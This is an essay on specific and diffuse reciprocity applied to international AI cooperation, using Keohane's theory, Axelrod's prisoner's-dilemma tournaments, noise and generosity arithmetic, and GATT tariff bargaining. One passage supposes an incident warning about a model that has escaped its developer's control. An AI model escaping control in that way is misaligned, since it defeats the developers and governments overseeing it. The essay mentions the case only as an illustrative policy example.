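# Specific and Diffuse Reciprocity in International AI Cooperation

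## Specific and diffuse reciprocity, and what states could exchange over AI

In international relations, reciprocity is exchange in which each side's conduct depends on the other's and the benefits are of roughly equal worth. Political scientists distinguish two main forms. In specific reciprocity, each government can name what it gave, what it got and from whom. For example, a government bans the export of a mineral its rival needs, and the rival bans the export of machinery in reply. Each later suspends its ban because the other does, and either would restore its ban if the other did. Diffuse reciprocity is looser. A government contributes something in the hope that others will do the same in time, but keeps no account of who owes what. It might, for instance, test a new AI model for dangerous abilities and publish the results for anyone to read, hoping that other governments will eventually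 publish results of their own.

Robert Keohane, then a professor of government at Harvard, drew the distinction in *Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane 1986). He started from the fact that world politics has no common government to enforce bargains between sovereign states, so any cooperation among them has to be consistent with self-help. Reciprocity seemed to offer a way to cooperate under that condition, and the word became popular with diplomats and theorists. But according to the article's abstract (*International Organization* 1986), writers on trade, international relations, game theory and social exchange each used it differently.

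### Contingency and equivalence

*Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler, 2018) describes the two parts of Keohane's general definition of reciprocity, contingency and equivalence. Contingency means that a state's behaviour toward another depends on what the other last did to it, so that "good is returned for good and bad for bad". Equivalence means that the response is roughly similar in value to the action that prompted it. Either can occur without the other. A state that answers a minor customs dispute with a full embargo acts contingently, but its response is out of proportion. Two states that each cut tariffs by a tenth for their own reasons make equivalent moves, but neither is responding to the other.

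In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equal value in a strict sequence, and any obligations are defined as the rights and duties of particular actors. Peeler's examples are a country that lowers its tariff on an item because another country did, and a state that reduces its stock of a weapon because its rival did.

Under diffuse reciprocity, partners measure the value of what they exchange less precisely than under specific reciprocity, a state may treat its partners as a group, and nobody fixes the order of the exchanges. A state that gives a benefit today may get its return years later, from a different member of the group and in a different situation. Peeler's example is the World Trade Organization's unconditional most-favoured-nation rule, which extends a tariff cut for one member to all members.

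Diffuse reciprocity is still contingent. In a note to the article, Keohane explained that cooperation then depends on the group continuing to function successfully rather than on how particular members behave. A state contributes its share "in the interests of continuing satisfactory overall results for the group" (Keohane, quoted in Ramel 2018, *How to understand international society differently*). The government in the opening example therefore practises diffuse reciprocity only if it would eventually stop publishing when nobody else contributed anything. If it would publish regardless, it is acting from generosity or self-interest. An outside observer will often be unable to tell a reciprocating state from a generous one, at least in the early years, when both behave alike.

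Keohane credited the idea to the sociologist Peter Blau, who distinguished economic from social exchange. Parties to an economic exchange specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. In social exchange, the parties do each other favours over time as part of a general pattern of obligation, without specifying exactly what each owes, as when neighbours lend each other tools.

Even specific reciprocity requires only loose equivalence. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* takes equivalence to mean that concessions must match, but not that they must be the same size. Without a common measure of value, the parties rely on norms and custom to decide what is fair, and negotiators can appeal to several competing principles of justice. Part of the return may also be intangible. Keohane discussed why patrons give their clients more goods than they receive, and theorists of social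 exchange answer that the client's political deference makes up the difference. A great power that supplies an ally with scarce technology on easy terms could likewise be receiving deference in return, which a comparison of the goods alone would not show.

### Strengths and liabilities

Keohane saw virtues and liabilities in both specific and diffuse reciprocity, as he wrote in the abstract of his *International Organization* article. He considered neither a perfect formula for cooperation and did not recommend one over the other.

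The main advantage of specific reciprocity is that it can start between states that distrust each other and share no sense of obligation. They can begin with a small exchange and stop as soon as the other side does. This requires only what Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, calls strategic trust, which is the belief, based on information about a particular partner's interests, that the partner gains more by continuing the relationship than by cheating. Frequent exchange over a short period supplies that information. Some risk remains when concessions are made in sequence, because the state that moves first can lose what it gave.

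Its weaknesses come from the same two parts of the definition. Contingency means that states return bad for bad as well as good for good, which can prolong a quarrel. One state punishes what it takes for a violation, and the other sees the punishment as an unprovoked first offence and punishes in turn. Keohane accepted that reciprocity may lead to a feud instead of an agreement. He also pointed to cases where a state cannot respond in kind. After Shiite hijackers seized a TWA airliner in June 1985, the United States could not decently have taken innocent Shiite hostages. When adversaries hold themselves to very different ethical standards, one may be unwilling to do what the other does, which makes strict reciprocity impossible.

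States also have trouble agreeing on whether two concessions are equivalent, because each side tends to rate its own high and the other's low, a problem called "biased equivalence" in Keohane's notes. They have to argue about this again with every new exchange, and the argument is likely to take longer the less alike the two items are.

It is also unclear how often states behave this way. Tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other side's last observed move) does remarkably well in laboratory games and computer tournaments, but Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) report in *Reciprocity in International Studies* that the evidence that real governments use it is mixed. They trace the formal idea to Lewis Fry Richardson's 1939 arms-race model, in which each state's level of arms responds to its rival's. In that model, a reduction by one side alone can, under certain conditions, lead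 both sides to reduce, but the model has little support in data on actual arms races. Reciprocity is therefore best understood as a strategy that states could benefit from and sometimes use, and calling a particular case reciprocal requires evidence that one state's actions depended on the other's.

Diffuse reciprocity spares states constant bargaining. They contribute according to a general standard and expect the benefits to even out over time. It can also cover events that nobody can foresee, which item-by-item exchange does badly. Rathbun's example is the mutual defence pact. Attacks on members are rare and almost never simultaneous, so members cannot regularly exchange actual benefits and can only exchange promises of help.

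States that rely on diffuse reciprocity risk being exploited. A partner may break its promise when the time comes to keep it, or free-ride on others' contributions in the meantime. Rathbun argues that strategic trust cannot sustain such an arrangement, because the members have no ongoing exchange to learn from, and that the arrangement depends instead on generalised trust, a disposition to believe that others are mostly trustworthy. He draws on decades of social psychology experiments in which people who entered a game expecting others to cooperate contributed more to common goods than people who faced the same incentives without that expectation, and tolerated some defection before withdrawing. In his studies of American debates over the League of Nations and the United Nations, the leaders willing to make binding commitments were those who expected good faith from their partners, and they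 had to weaken the design of both organisations to win over more suspicious colleagues.

These findings apply only partly to rival states. The experiments concern individuals, and a suspicious government may replace a trusting one at the next election. Rathbun also acknowledges that a generally trusting person can distrust a particular partner, which makes his argument harder to apply to the United States and China.

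Scholars also disagree about who can practise diffuse reciprocity. Ramel reports that constructivists, who stress identity and shared ideas in international relations, hold that it emerges only between actors with the same norms and values. Keohane, by contrast, defined norms as standards of behaviour to which even egoists could sometimes conform, so a state might do its share out of self-interest. If the constructivists are right, diffuse cooperation over AI will stay among allies. On Keohane's view, rivals could also take part if the common results were worth more to them than the advantage of holding back.

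### Between the two poles

Most real exchanges fall between these descriptions. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) accounts for them by separating the value of concessions from their timing, which Keohane's definitions combine. At one extreme, the two sides insist that concessions be of equal value and that each depend closely on the other. At the opposite extreme, they regard the value and timing of any single concession as irrelevant. In the remaining two patterns, both value and timing matter to the parties, but both sides are content with an exchange that is plainly unbalanced on one of them. The table shows the four patterns with invented examples from AI.

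| Pattern | Value of concessions | Timing of concessions | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reciprocity | Balanced | Balanced | Two states suspend comparable export bans on the same day |
| Unequal but prompt exchange | Unbalanced | Balanced | One state licenses a large shipment of chips, and its partner at once opens a single data centre to inspectors |
| Equal but delayed exchange | Balanced | Unbalanced | One state shares its test methods now, and its partner owes methods of similar worth once it has built a testing body |
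| Diffuse reciprocity | Of little concern item by item | Of little concern item by item | Several states publish safety research as they finish it |

The middle rows are useful because AI capabilities are so unequal. A state with few chips and no leading developers can rarely offer a stronger partner something of equal value at the same time, and a theory limited to the two poles would have to class their dealings as failures. A pair of states can also move between rows. The 2002 article tests its typology on relations between Moscow and Washington from 1947 to 1997 and finds that the pattern of reciprocity between them shifted during that period. Such shifts probably depend heavily on how long two governments expect to keep dealing with each other and how steadily they expect to benefit.

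### What states could exchange over AI

A few terms of AI policy recur in every case. An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities through training, in which developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models. Governments influence who has compute partly through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad, or to certain buyers, without a licence. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Other developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its commitments.

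Access to chips is the most familiar thing states could exchange, and the closest to ordinary trade. A government can grant, ration or refuse access to a particular partner. Officials can count chips and put a price on them, although the price is a poor measure of their strategic value. A government can easily withhold future licences, but the buyer will keep using chips that have already arrived even if the bargain collapses.

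States could also trade restraint in development. Under matched restraint, two states each agree to forgo comparable activities on condition that the other does the same, for instance by training no model with more than an agreed amount of computation. The whole bargain depends on verification, which is difficult because, unlike a shipment of goods with its customs records, a training run that did not take place leaves nothing to inspect.

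A warning about an incident, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control, resembles the defence pact in Rathbun's account because nobody knows when an incident will happen or which state will have to report it. One timely warning might be worth more than years of routine notices. It may also embarrass the sender or reveal a weakness, so a government has reasons to keep quiet when its partners most need the warning.

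States can share test methods and research without giving them up. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, can pass a testing procedure to a dozen counterparts with little work beyond explaining it. However, a detailed test for a dangerous ability can also serve as a guide to acquiring it, and research that makes models more reliable tends to make them more useful as well, including to a rival's military.

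Finally, states can exchange access to the models themselves. A government can arrange for a partner to use a model through the developer's servers, and can end that access if relations worsen. Once an open-weight model is released, however, partners and rivals can both download it, and nobody can recall the copies. Specific reciprocity depends on being able to withhold a benefit from a partner that does not reciprocate, and a state that has released an open-weight model can no longer withhold it.

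### Four questions for each case

Four questions help compare cases as different as a mineral ban and a published model: what do the two sides exchange, how do they judge whether the exchange is equal, who can see when one side defaults, and what is the response?

An account of what the parties exchange must include intangibles, such as deference or prestige, as well as goods and promises. The parties may judge equivalence by a common measure, such as the number of chips or the amount of computation, or by custom and a rough sense of fairness. They may also have agreed to accept an imbalance.

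A default is a failure to keep the undertaking, and states can make their response contingent on it only if somebody observes it. If a partner's breach is invisible, a state that wants to return bad for bad cannot respond to it, and may punish a partner that kept its word. It also matters whether the whole group can see the breach or only the injured state can, because a group cannot uphold a norm if it cannot see when the norm is broken.

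The simplest response to a breach is to commit one in return. Peeler describes an alternative, positive reciprocity, in which a state keeps complying after an apparent breach, perhaps because it first wants to verify that the breach happened and that the partner intended it. In a diffuse arrangement, the injured party may have no particular debtor to punish. The members can exclude the offender if they can withhold the benefit; otherwise they can shame it, tolerate it, or gradually stop contributing.

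## How each form sustains cooperation, worked in numbers

The threat of retaliation keeps a state to an agreement only if the state would lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the breach. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study when this holds. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two states have agreed to limit some activity. Each year, each state decides whether to keep to the limit (cooperate) or exceed it (defect) without seeing the other's decision, and each then receives points.

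| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 points each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 point each |

The conventional labels are T (temptation, 5) for defecting alone, R (reward, 3) for joint cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for joint defection and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The usual definition also requires 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

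Nobody has measured payoffs like these for an AI agreement, and real ones would differ between the two sides. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and how too little of one can cancel out plenty of another.

### How much future tit-for-tat needs

In a single round, each state does better by defecting. When rounds repeat, it has to weigh the gain from defecting now against later losses. The continuation weight, w, measures the shadow of the future as a number between 0 and 1. It is the value today of a point earned in the next round. If a government sees a 90% chance of another round and values a point in that round at 90% of a point now, its w is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

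Suppose B plays tit-for-tat. B's next move then depends only on A's last one, so A has just three patterns of play to compare:

- If A always cooperates, it earns R + wR + w²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − w).
- If A always defects, it earns T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w).
- If A defects and cooperates by turns, it earns T, S, T, S and so on, or (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Steady cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only when w meets both conditions, so the threshold here is 2/3.

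| Continuation weight w | A always cooperates | A always defects | A alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At w = 0.6, A no longer gains from outright cheating, but it still gains by breaking the limit every other year and accepting the retaliation in between. A threat that deters complete abandonment of an agreement can therefore be too weak to deter periodic violations.

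The threshold is not demanding. If w reflects only the chance of another round, 2/3 corresponds to an expected total of three rounds. However, reaching it does not guarantee cooperation. If B always defects, A's best reply is to defect too, at any value of w, so two patient states can stay stuck in mutual defection. Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because no future cooperation depends on it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement with a fixed expiry date and no prospect of renewal has this weakness.

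### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds show that tit-for-tat can work against a partner that calculates correctly, but not how it fares against the many other rules a partner might follow. Robert Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it against other rules in a computer tournament with entries mainly from experts in game theory. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most points over all its matches won.

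Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match, according to the score table reproduced in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). Two players who always cooperate get 600 each, and two who always defect get 200. The top eight places went to the eight programs that were "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning that they did not defect first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The lowest of them averaged 472, and the best of the rest averaged 401. The table also contains an example of the final-round problem. Two of the leading programs each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is exactly the score that results when a program cooperates with tit-for-tat for 198 rounds and defects in the last two.

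*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports Axelrod's second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first. This time they did not know how long a match would last, because each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. That implies a w of almost 0.997. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy for an opponent to understand.

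Later work supports the advice not to defect first, at least until the last few rounds, much more firmly than the advice to play tit-for-tat. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs (the 14 entries and the random one) into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the time, while the most successful program won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7% of these tournaments. Tit-for-tat also cannot outscore an opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does, and it came last by number of matches won. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival would therefore judge tit-for-tat quite differently from one that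 wants a high total score.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, which confirms the original result but also means that different random numbers might have produced another winner. Tit-for-tat benefited from a cooperative field. Players cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that worked well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best original entry came 16th, and it was not tit-for-tat.

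Governments also play far fewer rounds. Matches in the second tournament averaged 151 moves, which would take two states more than twelve years if they exchanged concessions every month. The programs also had the advantage of always knowing what their opponent had just done.

### What one false alarm does

A monitoring error is either a missed violation by the other side or a false alarm. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated from the start. In round 2, A's intelligence service mistakenly reports that B has defected.

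| Round | A's move | B's move | Points for A and B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | Both begin by cooperating |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | A misreads B's move as a defection |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | A retaliates for round 2 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | B retaliates for round 3, while A copies B's cooperation |
| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | A retaliates for round 4 |

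From then on the two sides take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Each is following its rule and, on the information it has, answering a real offence. This is the feud that Keohane warned of, and under tit-for-tat only another error can end it. If B overlooks one of A's defections, both sides return to cooperation, but if A misreads one of B's cooperative moves, both defect in every round after that and each gets 1 point a round.

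Over many rounds the errors accumulate, and the average payoff falls to 2.25. A's move in round 5 copies B's in round 4, which copies A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 5 belongs to a separate chain of copies, and the two chains never affect each other. Each misreading flips a chain from cooperation to defection or back. If false alarms and missed violations are equally likely, then after enough rounds each chain is as likely to be in defection as in cooperation, however it began. The four possible outcomes of a round are then equally common, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

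This result does not depend on the error rate, so better monitoring only slows the decline, though sometimes by enough to matter. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that a given move is cooperative drops from 100% to 75% in about seven rounds. With 1%, it takes about 34 rounds. If two governments review each other's conduct once a year, a 1% error rate would therefore do limited damage within the life of most agreements. If automated systems respond to each other every hour, the same rate would cause the drop to 75% in about a day and a half.

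Small deliberate violations can start the same feud. One entry in Axelrod's first tournament, Joss, played like tit-for-tat but occasionally defected without provocation. When the two played each other for 200 rounds, Joss scored 230 points and tit-for-tat scored 225, barely above the 200 each would have earned if both had defected throughout.

Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be switched to its opposite. Tit-for-tat fell below tenth place, and average cooperation dropped from 75% to 65% of moves. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had placed third in 1980, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It resembles tit-for-tat but adds routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection, which brought little benefit when moves always came out as intended. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the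 original entrants, many of whom would probably have written error correction into their programs if the rules had included noise.

### Generosity and contrition

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod 1995) compares three ways of coping with such errors: adding generosity to tit-for-tat, adding contrition to it, or using a different strategy called Pavlov, which switches its move whenever the previous payoff was low. Pavlov did not prove robust. One weakness is that it keeps switching back to cooperation against a partner that always defects. With the payoffs used here, that partner alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, as much as it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

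A generous player overlooks some fraction, g, of the defections it observes and cooperates anyway, which ends feuds quickly. When both players misread 1% of moves, overlooking a third of apparent defections raises their long-run average payoff from 2.25 to 2.98. Overlooking one in ten raises it to 2.92, so a little generosity recovers most of the payoff lost to errors.

Too much of it invites cheating. When a player defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which costs it R − S, or 3 points. For a very patient player, the single defection is unprofitable only if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. Constant defection earns 5 points whenever the partner overlooks it and 1 otherwise, and this averages less than 3 as long as g is below 1/2. The most generosity that is safe is the smaller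 of the two limits:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

Impatience lowers this limit, as does doubt about whether an agreement will last. With a continuation weight w below 1, the condition for a single defection becomes w(1 − g) ≥ 2/3. A pair with w = 0.9 can overlook at most about 26% of apparent defections, and a pair with w = 2/3 can overlook none.

When one tit-for-tat player retaliates against another, it starts the alternation shown in the table of payoffs above. At w = 0.9, alternation is worth 26.3 points and steady cooperation is worth 30, so the player would do better to let the offence pass, provided that the partner then goes on cooperating. Retaliation therefore makes sense mainly for its effect on what the partner expects in future.

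Evolutionary models, in which strategies that score well become more common from one generation to the next, support the same conclusion. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 finding that tit-for-tat does not win in the long run if players make random errors. In their simulation, it reduced the number of defectors but was then replaced by a more generous variant, which cooperated after about a third of defections.

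Contrition makes the player that caused the feud responsible for ending it. A contrite player that has defected by mistake cooperates while its partner retaliates. Suppose that a company in state A breaks the agreed limit against its government's orders. B defects in the next round while A cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. Each side earns 5 points over those two rounds instead of 6. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat is even more effective at quickly restoring cooperation when they have.

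The noise in that study consists of errors in carrying out a move, which the player making them can recognize. A false alarm is harder to put right. In the round-by-round example, B did nothing wrong in round 2, so it has nothing to be contrite about. A believes its retaliation was justified, so it is not contrite either. B then retaliates against what looks like an unprovoked defection, and the two take turns defecting, as plain tit-for-tat players would. Contrition helps with false alarms only if both sides accept the same record of events, such as a joint inspection body's finding. Even then, B may have to accept a penalty for something it did not do, which most governments would find very hard to explain at home.

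Reducing the temptation to cheat creates more room for forgiveness. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) finds that the strategies that do best under noise are generally the most forgiving, but are also easier to exploit. It also finds that stability is easier to reach when payoffs are more favourable to cooperation. In this example, a domestic penalty that cut the gain from exploiting the partner from 5 points to 4 would raise the safe limit on generosity from 1/3 to 2/3.

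### When a single defection could be decisive

If the monitoring state notices only a share d of real defections, rather than all of them as assumed so far, the condition becomes w × d × (1 − g) ≥ 2/3, leaving false alarms aside. Because patience (w), detection (d) and firmness (1 − g) are multiplied, a shortfall in one has to be made up by the others. With w = 0.9 and an 80% chance of detection, a state can safely forgive only 7% of the defections it sees. If the chance of detection is 70%, the product is 0.63 even with no generosity, and tit-for-tat no longer deters cheating. False alarms tighten the condition further, because a state that faces punishment whatever it does has less reason to cooperate.

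Tit-for-tat also limits punishment to the stakes of an ordinary round. One round of retaliation takes 3 points from the offender, so a breach that gains more than 3 points leaves the offender better off however long the relationship is expected to last. Ending cooperation for good is a stronger threat. At w = 0.9 it takes 18 points from the offender in present value, so it deters any breach that gains less than that. But if each side misreads 5% of the other's moves and a single false alarm ends the agreement, cooperation lasts only about ten rounds on average. A breach large enough to settle the contest may also leave no later rounds in which to punish anyone, as in the one-shot breakout game relevant to a pause in AI development.

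Generosity becomes riskier under these conditions. Suppose that A observes an apparent defection and thinks it genuine with probability p. If A overlooks a genuine defection, it suffers a further harm, L, that a prompt response would have prevented. If A retaliates against a false alarm, it starts a feud that, at w = 0.9, lowers its payoff from 30 to 26.3, a loss of 3.7 points. Overlooking the alarm is therefore better when pL is less than 3.7(1 − p). For a minor violation with L = 3, A should overlook the alarm if p is below 55%. If the harm is a hundred times as large, the limit falls to 1.2%, so A has to retaliate even when the alarm is almost certainly false. A partner facing the same stakes then has to respond to that retaliation.

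A state can escape this dilemma by checking whether an alarm is real before acting on it, as Peeler's positive reciprocity involves. The check must finish within the response window, the time in which the state can still answer a breakout effectively. If the state doesn't observe a real defection until the defection has succeeded, neither generosity nor firmness helps, because both are responses to what the state observes.

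### Indirect reciprocity

In diffuse reciprocity, a state may never receive anything back from the partner it helped. Nowak and Sigmund modelled a similar case, called indirect reciprocity. In each encounter, one player can help another at a cost, c, to itself, giving the recipient a larger benefit, b. Partners change constantly, so players don't expect to meet the same one again. Players help unless they know that the partner has refused to help someone else.

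Let q be the probability that a player knows its partner's record. A player that refuses to help saves c. The next time it needs help itself, the potential helper knows of the refusal with probability q and turns it down, which costs it b. Helping therefore pays when qb is greater than c, or q > c/b. In the same helping game between two fixed partners, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when w is at least c/b. The ratio is identical, and only the quantity that must exceed it is different. Two partners need to expect a long enough future together, while members of a changing group need to be well enough informed about one another's past. (If members also discount the future, the product of w and q has to exceed c/b.)

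Suppose an AI safety institute has developed a test for whether a model can help plan a cyberattack. Documenting the test and explaining it to a counterpart takes three weeks of work, and the counterpart saves ten weeks by not developing its own, so c/b is 0.3. Next year the institute will need a different test, which a third institute holds. If there is a 50% chance that the third institute will know whether the first shared its test, refusing to share saves three weeks now but loses five on average, so the first institute does better by sharing. If the chance is 20%, refusing loses only two weeks on average, and the institute does better by keeping the test to itself. If sharing the test would also expose a weakness in domestic systems that takes four weeks to repair, sharing requires seven weeks of work in total, and the necessary probability rises to 70%.

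A public register of who has shared what would be an inexpensive way to raise q, but it would have to record reasons as well as actions. An institute that refuses to help a known free-rider is upholding the norm, but it looks like a free-rider to an observer who sees only the refusal. Others may then refuse to help it, and the penalties spread to members that followed the norm.

Sharing can benefit the institute even if it gets nothing back from the others. For instance, outside users of its test may catch a dangerous model that would have caused damage across borders, or find mistakes in the test. If this benefit to the sender is s, the condition becomes q > (c − s)/b. When c is three weeks and s is one week, the necessary probability falls from 30% to 20%. When s is three weeks or more, it falls to zero. The institute will then share regardless of what the others do, and the situation is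 no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But the institute also loses leverage, because its partners have little reason to believe a threat to stop sharing when stopping would hurt the institute itself.

Indirect reciprocity captures only part of what Keohane meant by diffuse reciprocity, because it still assumes that players track individual records. In Keohane's account, a state may instead judge whether the group as a whole is producing satisfactory results, so the number of members matters in another way.

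### What changes with more than two members

Suppose that in each round there is a 5% chance that the group misreads a given member's conduct. With two members, the probability of a round without any error is 0.95², or about 0.90. With ten members, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If any apparent defection ends cooperation, cooperation would last about ten rounds on average in the pair and about two and a half in the group of ten, even if every member were honest. To match the pair, the group of ten would need to cut its error rate to about 1% per member.

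This calculation assumes the members share one reading of each member's conduct. If each of ten states instead relies on its own intelligence about the other nine, there are 90 separate readings in every round, and the chance that all are correct is about 1%. A shared monitoring body therefore becomes more useful as a group grows, provided the members trust it.

Punishment also works differently in a group. When A retaliates against B in a two-party exchange, only B loses the benefit, but in a group that produces a common good, retaliation hurts everyone. Suppose each of ten members can give up 3 points to contribute, and each contribution gives 1 point to every member, including the contributor. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 points and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If one stops, it still receives 9 points and gives up nothing, while the other nine gain only 6 each.

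The nine can punish the free-rider by no longer contributing, but then everyone gets nothing. The free-rider loses 9 points and the nine lose 54 between them. If only one of the nine stops contributing, the free-rider loses 1 point, and so does each of the eight members still contributing. The member that stopped gains 2 points, so the others cannot tell from its conduct whether it is punishing the free-rider or free-riding itself. Some of them may stop in turn, and cooperation can collapse even though no one intended to end it.

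Excluding the free-rider avoids this problem when the benefit can be withheld from one member, as access to a shared testing facility could be. The free-rider then gets nothing, and the other nine keep their 6 points each.

A group that cannot exclude anyone can still make itself less sensitive to error by tolerating a few apparent defections. If ten honest members keep cooperating as long as no more than two seem to have defected, the chance of getting through a round without a breakdown rises from 0.60 to 0.99. This tolerance has a drawback similar to that of generosity between two players. Two members could stop contributing for good, which would leave the rest with no margin for honest mistakes. Every member has an incentive to be one of those two, because each would gain 1 point a round compared with full cooperation.

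## Precedents in tariff bargaining and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Free riding is a serious problem in trade because a country that lowers a tariff for everyone also benefits partners that have offered nothing. Trade negotiators worked out a system in the 1930s and 1940s, at first as a way out of a tariff war. Pairs of states bargained over single products, and every member shared the results.

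### From the tariff war to the 1934 Act

In June 1930 President Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act, which raised American duties on hundreds of imports. Canada and several European countries responded by raising duties on American goods. World trade then collapsed, probably mostly because of the Depression, though exactly how much the tariffs contributed is uncertain. The retaliation also left governments with no obvious way to bring duties down again. Each had reason not to cut first, because it could offer its own cuts in exchange for other countries'. The United States was especially hard to bargain with, because Congress set the rates by statute and foreign governments could not know whether it would honour a deal.

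The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 allowed the president to reduce existing duties by up to half in agreements with other countries, without asking Congress to approve each agreement. The Act itself cut no tariffs, and the president's authority expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, which it did repeatedly. By the end of the decade the United States had signed agreements with about twenty countries.

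These agreements contained a most-favoured-nation clause, under which a country promises to treat its partner's goods as well as it treats any other country's. Until 1923 the United States used a conditional version. If it cut a duty for Brazil, Argentina got the same cut only after making a concession of equal worth. Under the unconditional version, Argentina gets the cut at once. The unconditional version also protects the original bargain. If Brazil makes a concession in return for a lower duty on its coffee, and the United States later agrees to an even lower duty for Colombia, Brazil's coffee gets that rate too. Without the clause, Brazil would lose the advantage it had bargained for.

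### How the GATT joined the two forms

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and extended this method to a whole group. An invented example shows how a round of negotiations worked. Country A charges a 30% duty on pumps and imports $100 million of them a year. Its negotiators are willing to reduce the duty to 20%, which would save foreign exporters $10 million a year if the volume of trade did not change.

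| Supplier | Pumps sold to A | Saving from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| B | $70 million | $7 million |
| C | $20 million | $2 million |
| All others | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the most-favoured-nation clause, every country in the table gets the cut, whether or not it offers a concession in return. C would offer concessions for at most $2 million of the benefit, so A does better to negotiate with B, which receives 70% of it. Under this principal-supplier rule, a country requests a cut from the importers for which it is the main source of the product. B offers to cut its wheat duty by ten points in return. A sells B $60 million of wheat a year and C sells it $20 million, so A's exporters save $6 million. A and B treat B's $7 million gain and A's $6 million gain as close enough for a fair exchange.

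C has now gained $2 million on pumps and $2 million on wheat without giving anything. But A and B are also negotiating with C over other products, and every offer stays provisional until the end of the round. If C offers too little, A can shrink its cut on pumps before anybody signs. A can also define the product more narrowly, so that the lower duty covers only the type of pump that B makes. Germany's 1902 tariff, for example, had a special rate for cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres, a description that fit Swiss cattle and very few others.

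At the end of the round, each country lists its new maximum duties in a schedule that it must honor toward every member. Specific reciprocity produced the cuts, and the clause spread their benefits as diffuse reciprocity does. A member received thousands of reductions it had not negotiated, and over successive rounds the others expected it to contribute some of its own.

Members also tolerated some lasting imbalance. The notes to *Reciprocity in international relations* mention trade preferences for developing countries, which members exempted from full reciprocity, and later arguments over when newly industrialising countries should "graduate" to equal obligations. But an exempted country that offered no tariff cuts had little influence over which products the others chose for theirs. Textiles and farm goods, in which many poorer countries were strong, stayed heavily protected for decades.

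Item-by-item bargaining slowed as membership grew. In the Kennedy Round of 1964–67, the industrial countries therefore started from a common formula, a 50 percent cut on manufactured goods, and bargained over the exceptions. They judged equivalence by each country's whole list of exceptions, which moved the exchange somewhat closer to diffuse reciprocity.

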